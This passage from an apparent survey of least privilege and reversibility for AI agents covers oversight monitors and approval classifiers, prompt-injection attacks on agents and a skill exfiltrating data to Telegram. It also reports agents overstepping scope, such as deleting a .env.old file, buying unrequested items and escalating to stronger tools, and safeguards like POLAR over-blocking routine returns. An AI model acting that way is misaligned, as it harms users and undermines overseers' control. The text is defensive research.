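3. The software restores the project, removes one permission, and runs the same task with the same instruction file.
4. It repeats step 3 for every other permission, starting from the full list each time.

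Let A(C) be the set of operations the full sandbox allows and A(C₋ₚ) the set it allows without permission p. The task did not need p if the program passes the tests both with and without p, and A(C₋ₚ) ⊊ A(C). The second condition matters because permissions overlap. For example, removing permission to read one file changes nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder. Testing n permissions takes n + 1 runs.

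The method flagged all 314 files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took about 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. These results are promising, but the problem was easy. Every trial used the same model and the same task, renaming a function, which needs so few permissions that almost anything an attacker demanded would look unnecessary.

If the agent succeeds without a permission, the task did not need it, at least as far as the tests check, but if the agent fails, it may have needed the permission or chosen a bad plan. The researchers also point out that a task may need one of two permissions without needing either one in particular. If either of two editing tools can rename the function, the agent can lose one but not both. A task may therefore have several minimal sets of permissions rather than a single right answer for a model or a person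 to find.

Rerunning a task also requires that repeating it does no harm and that the result can be checked automatically. Software repairs meet these conditions much better than the office assistant's payments do, since a firm can't pay a supplier four times to learn which permissions the payment needed.

### Rules written by users

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether ordinary users are better protected when they set an AI agent's limits themselves. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The instructions called for 11 of the actions. The other 7 went beyond the instructions and included buying a lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting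 an old timesheet.

One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Decided on every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote their own rules |
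|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the software asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their 14.5-point gap with the second group was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the requested actions. Writing rules reduced interruptions but did not reliably save time over a single day once Yan included the time spent on the rules.

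Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to decide on each action later, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The few "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions, but they also stopped 11 that the day's instructions required, so about a quarter of what they blocked was legitimate work.

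One of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, is arguably just helpful, and nearly everyone approved it. Without it, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains. The reason for the pattern is unclear. People who had chosen "ask" may have felt that they had already taken precautions, or the rule may have filtered out the most suspicious participants, who chose "never". Everyone may also have been more relaxed because the simulation involved no real money or private data. Yan added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

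The second group's results suggest that participants' approvals were a bigger problem than the model's ability to spot unrequested actions. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, along with 3 of the 11 requested ones. Participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions. If the software had blocked all ten referred actions instead, it would have prevented every unrequested action, but also three requested ones.

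A written rule also has to be applied to the right tools. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort 120 tools by their consequences, using only their names, descriptions and accepted inputs. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they covered and blocked 4% of the tools they did not cover.

### Approving commands during long sessions

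Coding agents have long relied on people to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, ran a controlled study of this safeguard with 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, and they did worse as sessions lengthened. An automated classifier, a program that allows or blocks each proposed action, stopped the command 89% of the time.

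Anthropic sells the product, so it benefits from a result that favors its software over the user. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk, and they probably knew less about which commands were normal. But people would have to be more than six times as vigilant on their own projects to match the classifier. Unfamiliarity also doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, since the testers should have come to know the project better.

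A reviewer has to allow legitimate commands as well as catch dangerous ones, because one that refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The two percentages measure how well the testers and the classifier dealt with leftover authority, but they don't include the legitimate commands that either one stopped.

Anthropic built the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode after finding that users accepted about 93% of permission requests. It has also published a less favorable result, reported by Tu and Tu, in which the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 selected actions where an agent had done more than its user wanted. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests found more misses.

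Adding a human reviewer after the classifier might help only a little. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands and a person misses 86.4%, about 9.5% would still get past both (0.11 × 0.864 ≈ 0.095), assuming their mistakes are independent. If people are more likely to miss the commands that the classifier misses, the reviewer would help even less.

### How a wrong permission set causes harm

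An agent with more permissions than its task needs can do damage even without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) examines how coding agents exceed the scope of harmless requests. In one example, three of four widely used products, given the same job, deleted a file called `.env.old` that they should have left alone. Files with names like this often hold old settings and passwords. The agents had permission to delete files, and the user had not forbidden this deletion, since few people think to list everything an agent should leave alone.

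An agent may also need a permission at first but not later. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes an agent that has to copy a timeout setting from one program file to another. It needs the second file for only part of the job, but an ordinary sandbox would leave that file accessible for the whole run. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access when the agent reaches the stage that requires the file and withdraws it when that stage ends. The agent can request only access that the task's rules already list, so it cannot persuade the system to open an unrelated file. This reduces unneeded access without blocking the edit, provided that whoever wrote the rules foresaw that the agent would need the second file.

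Researchers can measure how much work restrictions block by running the same tasks with and without them. The coding benchmark in *Permission Denied* (2026) restricts access to the network, files and administrator privileges, each at one of three levels of strictness, and compares the agent's success and costs with those of an unrestricted agent. The agent gets no warning about the limits, so it encounters them as ordinary errors while working.

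Excess permissions may be more dangerous when an agent lacks one it needs, because it might use them instead. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, agents that ran into errors turned to more powerful tools. Those errors were temporary connection faults, however, and an agent may behave better after a clear refusal that explains the reason, which Progent provides.

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults applies here too, since people notice a missing permission much sooner than an unnecessary one. An agent's permissions will therefore tend to accumulate unless they expire or someone tests whether the agent still needs them.

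## Experiments on undoing and holding back irreversible actions

An unnecessary permission does less damage if someone can undo what the agent does with it. Requiring actions to be reversible also limits the harm from ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder. To enforce this requirement, software must determine before an action runs whether anyone could undo it.

### Inverses, compensation and disclosure

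*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) calls an action reversible if another action can put the world back exactly as it was. Renaming a file is reversible because the agent can restore the old name. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a later action can leave things in an acceptable state. Booking a ticket is compensable if the traveller can cancel it for a fee. An action is irreversible if no later action can reverse or compensate for it, or if doing so would cost too much. Deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible.

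Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in its least reversible class, even if the sender can later delete the message. A correction repairs most of the harm if the office assistant gives a supplier the wrong delivery date, but it does not help if the assistant sends the supplier another firm's bank details. A rule that depends only on the tool's name cannot separate these cases, so the stricter classification is safer, though it also delays many harmless messages.

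Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. The system has a complete record of the prior state.
2. The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose the assistant overwrites a supplier's account number in the firm's payment list. A log may contain the old number, but if the assistant can't edit the list again, an administrator has to restore it. If the bank has already sent a payment to the wrong account, correcting the list does not bring the money back.

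An actor can undo an action only if its permissions let it restore the earlier state, and this requirement conflicts with least privilege. Removing permissions can turn a reversible action into one that the actor cannot undo. For example, an assistant that may delete calendar entries but not create them cannot restore an entry it deleted. The firm could give the power to restore entries to separate software, which would also keep the saved copies away from a hijacked agent.

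Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the user's wishes, no plan can fully satisfy the user. This follows directly from the definitions, but it implies that the problem can be reduced only by changing the tools or moving the irreversible step later in the workflow. They also define ρ as the share of a task's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse, and claim that an agent taking *n* actions should expect at least (1 − ρ)*n* of them to cause unavoidable harm. This claim doesn't follow, because agents don't use all their tools equally often. If nine of the office assistant's twelve tools changed nothing or had an exact inverse, the formula would predict at least three harmful actions out of twelve, but the assistant might spend all twelve reading email.

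### Learned resets and reachability penalties

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, worked on this problem before language-model agents existed. When a robot practises a task, someone usually has to put everything back between attempts. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained one policy to attempt the task and another to return to the starting point. The software also learned to estimate whether the return would succeed, and it stopped an attempt that was about to enter a state the robot could not leave. In their experiments, this reduced both manual resets and actions that led to such states. However, the software has to learn the estimate from experience, and a firm would not want its assistant to make payments to learn which ones it can recover.

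*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily an agent can get from its present state to another. The reachability of a state N steps away is γᴺ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. This value is averaged over chance events and calculated for the best available policy. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. The method penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach. Deleting the only copy of a file would bring a large penalty, because the agent could no longer reach any state that contains the file. The penalty discourages such actions but doesn't prevent them, since a large enough reward can outweigh it.

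### Saving the earlier state

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built GoEX, an early undo system for language-model agents, and described it in *GOEX*. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check a proposed command, so GoEX runs the action first and then lets the user keep or reverse it. For databases, it can use a transaction, a group of changes that the database either makes permanent or discards as a whole. For files, it can use Git, which keeps earlier versions. Both are dependable within their limits, but an open transaction may make other users wait, and Git tracks only the folder in which someone has set it up.

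Many web services offer neither. For these, GoEX can ask a language model to write the undo command, and it records which commands work so that it can reuse them. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this offers no guarantee and accept that the model may be wrong once for each kind of action. One such error could mean losing a customer database. For databases and files, GoEX can first test the generated undo command in an isolated container. But the language model also writes the small imitation database for that test, and it might leave out the detail that makes the undo fail.

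*CoAgent* (2026) describes a system that instead builds an undo into each tool before any agent uses it. Each tool has a part that saves whatever the undo will need, a part that acts, and a part that restores the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies its structure and contents, since nothing could reconstruct them afterward. Tools that send external email or make payments are tagged as unrecoverable. The software holds back calls to these tools until every agent ahead of the caller in a fixed order has made its changes final. An agent therefore can't send an email based on another agent's work that the system may still undo.

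Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also erase its memory of what it did afterward. An agent returned to a point before it paid an invoice may pay it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together and lets the agent keep information from the abandoned attempt. This works for files and running programs, but it cannot recall money from a bank. Waghmare and Sufi point to another system, ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what a restored agent may try again. Such precautions are uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and describes rollback as the rarest function.

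An undo command can help even if it doesn't always work. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested TaskVM, an interface that marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible and warns the user about effects it cannot undo. TaskVM restored the protected earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents running the same model failed to do so in all eight of their trials, but they had no restore command, so the comparison mostly confirms that the command was useful. Across the whole benchmark, TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as one agent and three times as long as the other.

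### Compensating actions in reverse order

When a service doesn't keep earlier versions, an agent can pair each step with an action that offsets it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts this method from the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. Each step T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ has a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. When step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁. For example, an agent that has booked a hotel and then a train, but cannot get a flight, cancels the train and then the hotel.

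The order of undoing matters when two actions change the same thing. Suppose the office assistant moves an invoice's due date from May 1 to May 2, and then to May 3. Undoing the later change first returns the date to May 2 and then to May 1. Undoing the earlier change first sets the date to May 1 and then to May 2, which leaves it wrong. The procedure that Zhai and colleagues print in their paper goes through the actions in their original order, so following it literally would cause this error.

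Their procedure also finds the earliest action that conflicts with the user's new wishes and undoes every change from that point on, including any that were still fine. In tests with simulated tools, its results were about as good as those from starting again, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. SagaLLM records which steps depend on which, so it can cancel only the bookings that a failure affects.

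Chang and Geng describe the outcome of a failed saga as a "coherently compensated return to the original state". That is too strong for outside services. For example, a hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and it may have turned away another guest in the meantime. Sagas also make each step final as it completes, so other people can see and act on a half-finished plan before the system cancels it.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a related system, STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud computing services. It groups repair steps into limited transactions and keeps a stack of the actions taken. After each transaction, a severity score determines whether the changes stay or a separate undo agent reverses them. The protection therefore depends on what the score measures. If it measured only whether the service was running, a repair that restored the service but exposed customer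 records would stay in place.

### When the agent doesn't know whether it acted

An agent can't choose the right compensation unless it knows what happened. A payment service may charge a customer and then lose its connection before confirming the charge. The agent sees an error, tries again, and charges the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 12 simulated business tasks, running each task with and without this fault. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault. When it occurred, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases where they had succeeded without it. Retrying produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of trials. These rates do not show how often duplicates happen in practice, because the researchers caused the fault in every one of these trials.

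A known remedy is an idempotency key, a code that the agent attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. For the three tasks whose servers checked the code, the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. But most of the other servers ignored the code, so the overall share of trials with duplicates fell only to 45.4%. A private log of the agent's requests helped even less, leaving duplicates in 51.7% of trials, because the agent could not tell from the log whether the server had acted. Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends partly on the service that receives the request, which the firm may not control.

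### Refusing calls that have no way back

POLAR blocks an action unless it first finds a way to undo or compensate for it. An expert describes each tool in advance, including which other tools could reverse its effects, and the software checks the description against the current data. An exact inverse scores *w*, the expert's confidence in the description. Compensation scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the share lost, for example to a fee. Irreversible actions score zero. With *w* = 0.95, compensation that loses 10% scores 0.855, above Kang and colleagues' threshold of 0.80. If it loses 20%, the score falls to 0.76 and the software blocks the action.

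When recovery takes several steps, the lowest-scoring step sets the overall score. This catches a single irreversible step but doesn't count losses that add up, so ten cancellations with a 10% fee each get the same score as one.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two strongest models scored lower than before. The worst result was in the shop, where the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR most often blocked this model from processing returns and exchanges, which are routine for a shop and may be what the customer wanted.

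In another test, the researchers removed so many recovery options that POLAR refused nearly every change. A small model still gained 0.087 on the airline tasks, compared with 0.080 with the full system. The search for a recovery path may therefore have added nothing, and the gain may have come from stopping a weak model from making wrong changes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a task score does not measure how much harm the system prevented.

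### Classifying 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools by how reversible each tool's worst effect is. The tools came from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Narrower rules can lower a tool's class for particular inputs. Unknown tools go into the least reversible class, in line with fail-safe defaults.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Share |
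|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside change | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1 | The actor can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2 | Compensation is possible at a known, limited cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | 115 | 21.5% |

Among the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in R4. These figures reflect the worst each tool can do, not what agents usually do with it. For example, a tool that can run any database update is in R4, even though a firm can reverse many updates if it saves the old values.

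The classifications are also drafts, which the researchers prepared with help from AI. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings proposed by an AI system, and rated 148. Half of these ratings matched the draft, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class and 6 put it in a more reversible one. The greatest disagreement was over exact restoration. The review covered all 31 tools in R1 and left only one there. Applying the review's results for each class to the whole registry would raise R4's share from 21.5% to about 31%. Neither figure is an independent measurement, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on what a reviewer assumes about backups, access and outside observers.

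The same action can have different results on different machines. Closing a browser tab, for example, may discard unsaved text. In tests with simple text boxes, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. With an editor for formatted text, all three browsers lost it. A label based on the words "close tab" will therefore be wrong for some users.

### Replaying recorded attacks

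Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes as a safeguard by working out where different rules would have required approval in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AgentDojo and τ²-bench. Their own rule, the session guard, requires approval before actions in R2, R3 and R4. It also treats any call that could send data out as R4 if the agent has already read data in that session, unless the destination is on an approved list.

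The recordings contained 47 successful attacks. In 29 of them, the researchers could identify the action that served the attacker. The table shows how many of these 29 actions each rule would have held for approval and how often it would have interrupted the 1,209 runs without an attack.

| Rule | Attack actions held | Approval requests in runs without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
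| Ask before every action that changes data | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web reading treated as harmless | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

All 11 of the session guard's extra cases depend on how it treats opening a web page. Opening a page can leak a secret, because an agent could put it in the page's address, which the request sends to the site's server. If the guard treats opening a page as ordinary reading, it holds the same number of attack actions as the simpler rule that covers every change to data.

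The guard added nine approval requests overall, an increase of 0.5%, but this average depends on the mix of tasks. Of the 1,209 runs, 1,112 were customer service tasks in which the two rules produced the same number of requests. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where all the extra attack cases occurred, requests in ordinary runs rose by 38%, from 34 to 47. A firm whose agents browse the web all day would probably see an increase closer to 38%. Both rules would also interrupt most work. Of the 770 ordinary runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request under the guard.

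Nobody actually stopped an agent in this study. A live agent might have tried another route after a refusal, or a person might have approved the attack, as people often do with risky steps. The 29 of 29 result also leaves out the 18 successful attacks that the researchers could not trace to one action. The result is evidence that apparently harmless reading deserves attention, but it does not show that the guard would stop every attack.

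### Exact restoration can destroy later work

Restoring the earlier state exactly is sometimes the wrong thing to do. Suppose an assistant edits a price list that several employees share:

1. At ten o'clock, the software saves a copy of the list, and the assistant changes the first paragraph.
2. At eleven, Ana adds a new discount to the last paragraph.
3. At noon, someone notices that the assistant's change was a mistake and restores the saved copy.

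The list now matches the ten o'clock version byte for byte, so the restoration meets the definition of an exact inverse, but it has also erased Ana's discount.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation with four small text files and compared three ways of recovering. The crudest restores the whole saved copy. A more careful one restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four files.

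| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Makes no change | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Makes no change | Makes no change |

When the careful methods make no change, the later work is safe, but the agent's mistake remains and someone has to fix it.

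The same thing happened with databases. After an agent created a table and another user added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the other user's row. A conditional update avoids this when the agent has only changed a value. For example, after an agent changes a price from $10 to $12, the undo sets it back to $10 only if it is still $12.

In Git, a commit is a saved set of changes. When another person had added a commit after the agent's, the instruction to go back one commit removed that person's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this. All of these tests made the edits one at a time, so they do not show what happens if someone saves a change between the check and the restoration.

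When several agents are working, the software also has to track which changes belong to which task. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that goes with it into every system it touches. To cancel a task, the software would reverse only the changes with that identifier, using saved versions where they exist and compensation elsewhere. This is a research proposal, and it leaves open when to reverse a task and when to let the agent repair its own partial work.

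### Which harms an undo can limit

If an agent may act alone only where someone can restore the earlier state, it cannot permanently destroy or corrupt the data the rule covers, as long as it cannot reach the saved copies and someone notices the damage in time. The rule also helps where other restrictions fall short. Muruaga's rules, for example, still let a hijacked agent delete some files and create false calendar events, but a firm with saved copies could reverse most of these changes.

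An undo doesn't remove the harm done before anyone uses it. If an assistant deletes a clinic's appointment list at nine and a backup restores it at noon, the staff have still spent the morning without it. Saved copies also expire. CoAgent deletes its saved state once the agent's session commits, so it can't undo an error discovered after that.

Where the rule allows compensation, small costs can accumulate. An agent that loses $25 on each of 200 cancelled bookings has lost $5,000. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should either ask before taking a compensable action or draw on a budget approved in advance. With a budget of $500, the agent would have to stop after 20 cancellations.

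The firm can only prevent, delay or require approval for disclosures and final payments. An email held in an outbox for an hour can still be cancelled, because no outsider has seen it, but the delay helps only if someone checks the outbox during that hour.

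## Measurements of the permissions that deployed systems hold and use

In the experiments, researchers chose the tasks and usually knew which permissions those tasks needed. Measuring how much unneeded permission people grant in ordinary work requires examining software that people wrote for their own purposes. Conventional programs are the easiest to start with because their code stays the same from one request to the next. An analyst can list the operations a program performs and compare them with its permissions.

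### Cloud applications

Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) made this comparison for serverless applications in *Permissions on the Loose*. In serverless computing, a developer writes small functions, and a cloud provider runs each one when something triggers it, such as a customer uploading a photo. Each function has permissions to use other cloud services, such as databases. The study covered 789 applications from public code repositories, with 1,293 functions in total, all written for Amazon Web Services (AWS).

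The researchers' software, PrivLess, reads a function's code, finds each call to a cloud service and looks up the permission the call requires. The excess permissions are those the developer granted but the code does not require.

PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications (47.7%). The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions to code that needed 1,896, so in principle they could have removed 99.65% of them. That percentage mostly reflects 184 applications that held about 98% of all the permissions (calculated from the paper's averages). Their developers had used wildcards, which grant every permission that matches a pattern, such as all operations on a storage service. For the other 605 applications, the possible reduction was 62%. The paper's introduction and results give different averages for the permissions per application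 (419 and 683), so the medians are a safer guide.

In five case studies, Yeboah-Duako and Datta found they could cut permissions by 83% to 99.8%. The smallest cut was in a to-do list application. Its developer had given all five functions the same six permissions on one database table, for a total of 30, but each function needed only one. The function that displays the tasks could therefore also delete them. The largest cut was in an application whose ten functions held 3,110 permissions and needed 7. Its developer had given every function wildcard permissions for whole services, and the total counts a permission once for each function that holds it. In another application, 517 of the 570 permissions belonged to a deployment tool that the running functions did not need.

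The researchers report testing whether 31 of the 64 functions in the case studies still worked with reduced permissions. On a local imitation of AWS, 23 functions worked with both the original and the reduced permissions, 6 failed with both, 1 failed only with the reduced permissions, and 1 could not run. Across these tests and further ones on AWS itself, they attribute only one failure to the reduction. It happened because PrivLess had missed a call made through third-party code. Such missed calls could also inflate the measured excess elsewhere, since a permission looks unnecessary if PrivLess doesn't find the call that uses it.

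The sample also consists of public code, some of which may be demonstrations that no firm relies on. An unneeded permission is not itself a harm, but some would be very useful to an attacker. Twelve applications held permissions of the kind that can switch off logging or delete alarms, and none needed them.

### Steps that share permissions

Parts of a job can hold permissions they don't need even when a developer grants the job only what it needs. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, such as testing and publishing code, for projects stored on GitHub. Each job consists of steps that all share the job's permissions, and many steps run third-party code. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2026) describes a job in which one step identifies the files affected by a proposed change and another posts comments on the proposal. The job needs write access to proposals to post comments, but the first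 step gets that access too and could use it to approve the change. In March 2025, attackers took over the third-party code behind that first step, in an attack that affected an estimated 23,000 repositories.

Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from 500 workflows in popular repositories. They classed 5,986 jobs (46.3%) as over-privileged, meaning that at least one step would hold a permission that only another step needed. Among jobs with more than one step they could assess, the share was 97%. Most of the jobs not classed as over-privileged either had only one such step, and so could not meet the definition, or used code for which the researchers had no data.

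They calculated these figures from a catalogue of the permissions that common steps require, not from what developers had granted. The 46.3% is therefore an estimate of the excess that would remain if every developer chose the job's permissions perfectly. Actual grants are probably broader. In an earlier count, which Moazen and colleagues cite, 99.8% of workflows had write access to the repository where read access would have been enough.

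The result also depends on which permissions researchers choose to count. When the researchers ran 39 of the jobs they had flagged, 38 had at least one step that did not use all of the job's permissions. The number fell to 14 when they ignored permission to read public data. Write access is the greater concern, and in a separate group of 42 over-privileged jobs, an average of six steps per job had write access that only one step needed. Coding agents have the same problem when their sub-agents share one set of permissions, and CapScope reduced it by giving each sub-agent its own set.

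### Agents with their users' permissions

An agent's excess permissions are harder to count because its task changes with every request. Many agents start with all of their user's permissions. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a user connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of access token that covers repositories. The agent then has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository the user can access, even if the user only wants one bug fixed in one of them.

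Few developers write down what their coding agents are permitted to do. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports that only 31 of 6,145 configuration files for coding agents (about 0.5%) declared explicit permissions, compared with 33% of 24,436 GitHub Actions workflow files. The true gap may be smaller, because some developers probably set their agents' limits elsewhere, such as in unpublished personal settings.

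Skill documents can lead an agent to use more of this authority. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, profiled 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces and found evidence that half could run shell commands. A skill's author can list the tools the skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers had such a list. Of those lists, 59% left out something the skill could do. The list also does not restrict the skill. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available.

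Researchers who studied Android apps and browser extensions found the opposite error, with developers requesting more permissions than their software used. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app cannot use a permission it has not requested, so its developer finds out about an omission, whereas a skill works just as well with an incomplete list of permissions.

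A skill can have access to a shell without misusing it. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for skills that did more than a task required. The software generated tasks for skills with suspicious actions, then counted an action as excessive if the user's request did not authorise it or if the task could succeed without it. It confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. One of these skills, meant to chart the hours a user had spent on focused work, also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the computer's network settings and command history for transmission. The 9.6% may be too low, because the software tested only actions that already looked inconsistent with the skill's stated purpose.

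### A sample of 998,481 tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents through the company's public API. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

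Anthropic's model Claude assigned all of these labels because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the data. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, although customers may also review an agent's work later, which Claude could not see. The 80% figure also calls for caution because it counts weak and strong safeguards equally.

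Anthropic also had no reliable way to link the calls into sessions, so Claude judged each call separately. This matters most for judgments of reversibility. If an agent copies a private record into a shared folder, the copy looks easy to delete, but another agent may then publish the record. Harm that builds up over several calls would not appear in the 0.8%.

The sample also gives more weight to long jobs. A coding agent that edits files 200 times can contribute 200 calls, most of them easy to undo, while an agent that sends one email contributes one. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, so an office assistant that mostly writes to customers would probably have a much higher share of irreversible actions. Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, an agent takes an irreversible action once in every 125 calls on average. That share is far below the 21.5% of tools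 in Waghmare and Sufi's least reversible class, but they rated each tool by its worst effect.

Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on the most complex ones. One likely reason for the difference is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### Approvals and settings in Claude Code

In Anthropic's data on whole Claude Code sessions, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work. That may work well for code, which they can test before releasing it, but interrupting the agent can't undo a message it has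 already sent.

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives more recent figures. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they were willing to refuse some things. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove that people were careless. But habit is a plausible part of the explanation, because the 1,053 testers missed most of the planted commands.

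The 97% excludes commands that users had allowed in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A rule can be narrow, such as permission to run one project's tests, but 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. (Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule.) A Python program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, so permission to run any Python program is nearly as broad as permission to run any command.

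A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the software not to ask again about a shell command. Some other products are permissive by default. OpenCode, for example, allows nearly everything inside the project folder, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. It asks for approval mainly before the agent works outside that folder or reads a file of the kind that usually holds passwords.

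### Comparisons of harm and output

The same announcement compares manual approval with automatic mode, which relies on the classifier. The comparison uses sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety software had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in automatic mode.

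These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use, and even their ratio could mislead. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 50 involved serious harm, and the safety software flagged all 50. If it flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,100 automatic ones overall, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The announcement does not give the number of sessions in each mode or the share that the software flagged, so outsiders cannot rule out this possibility.

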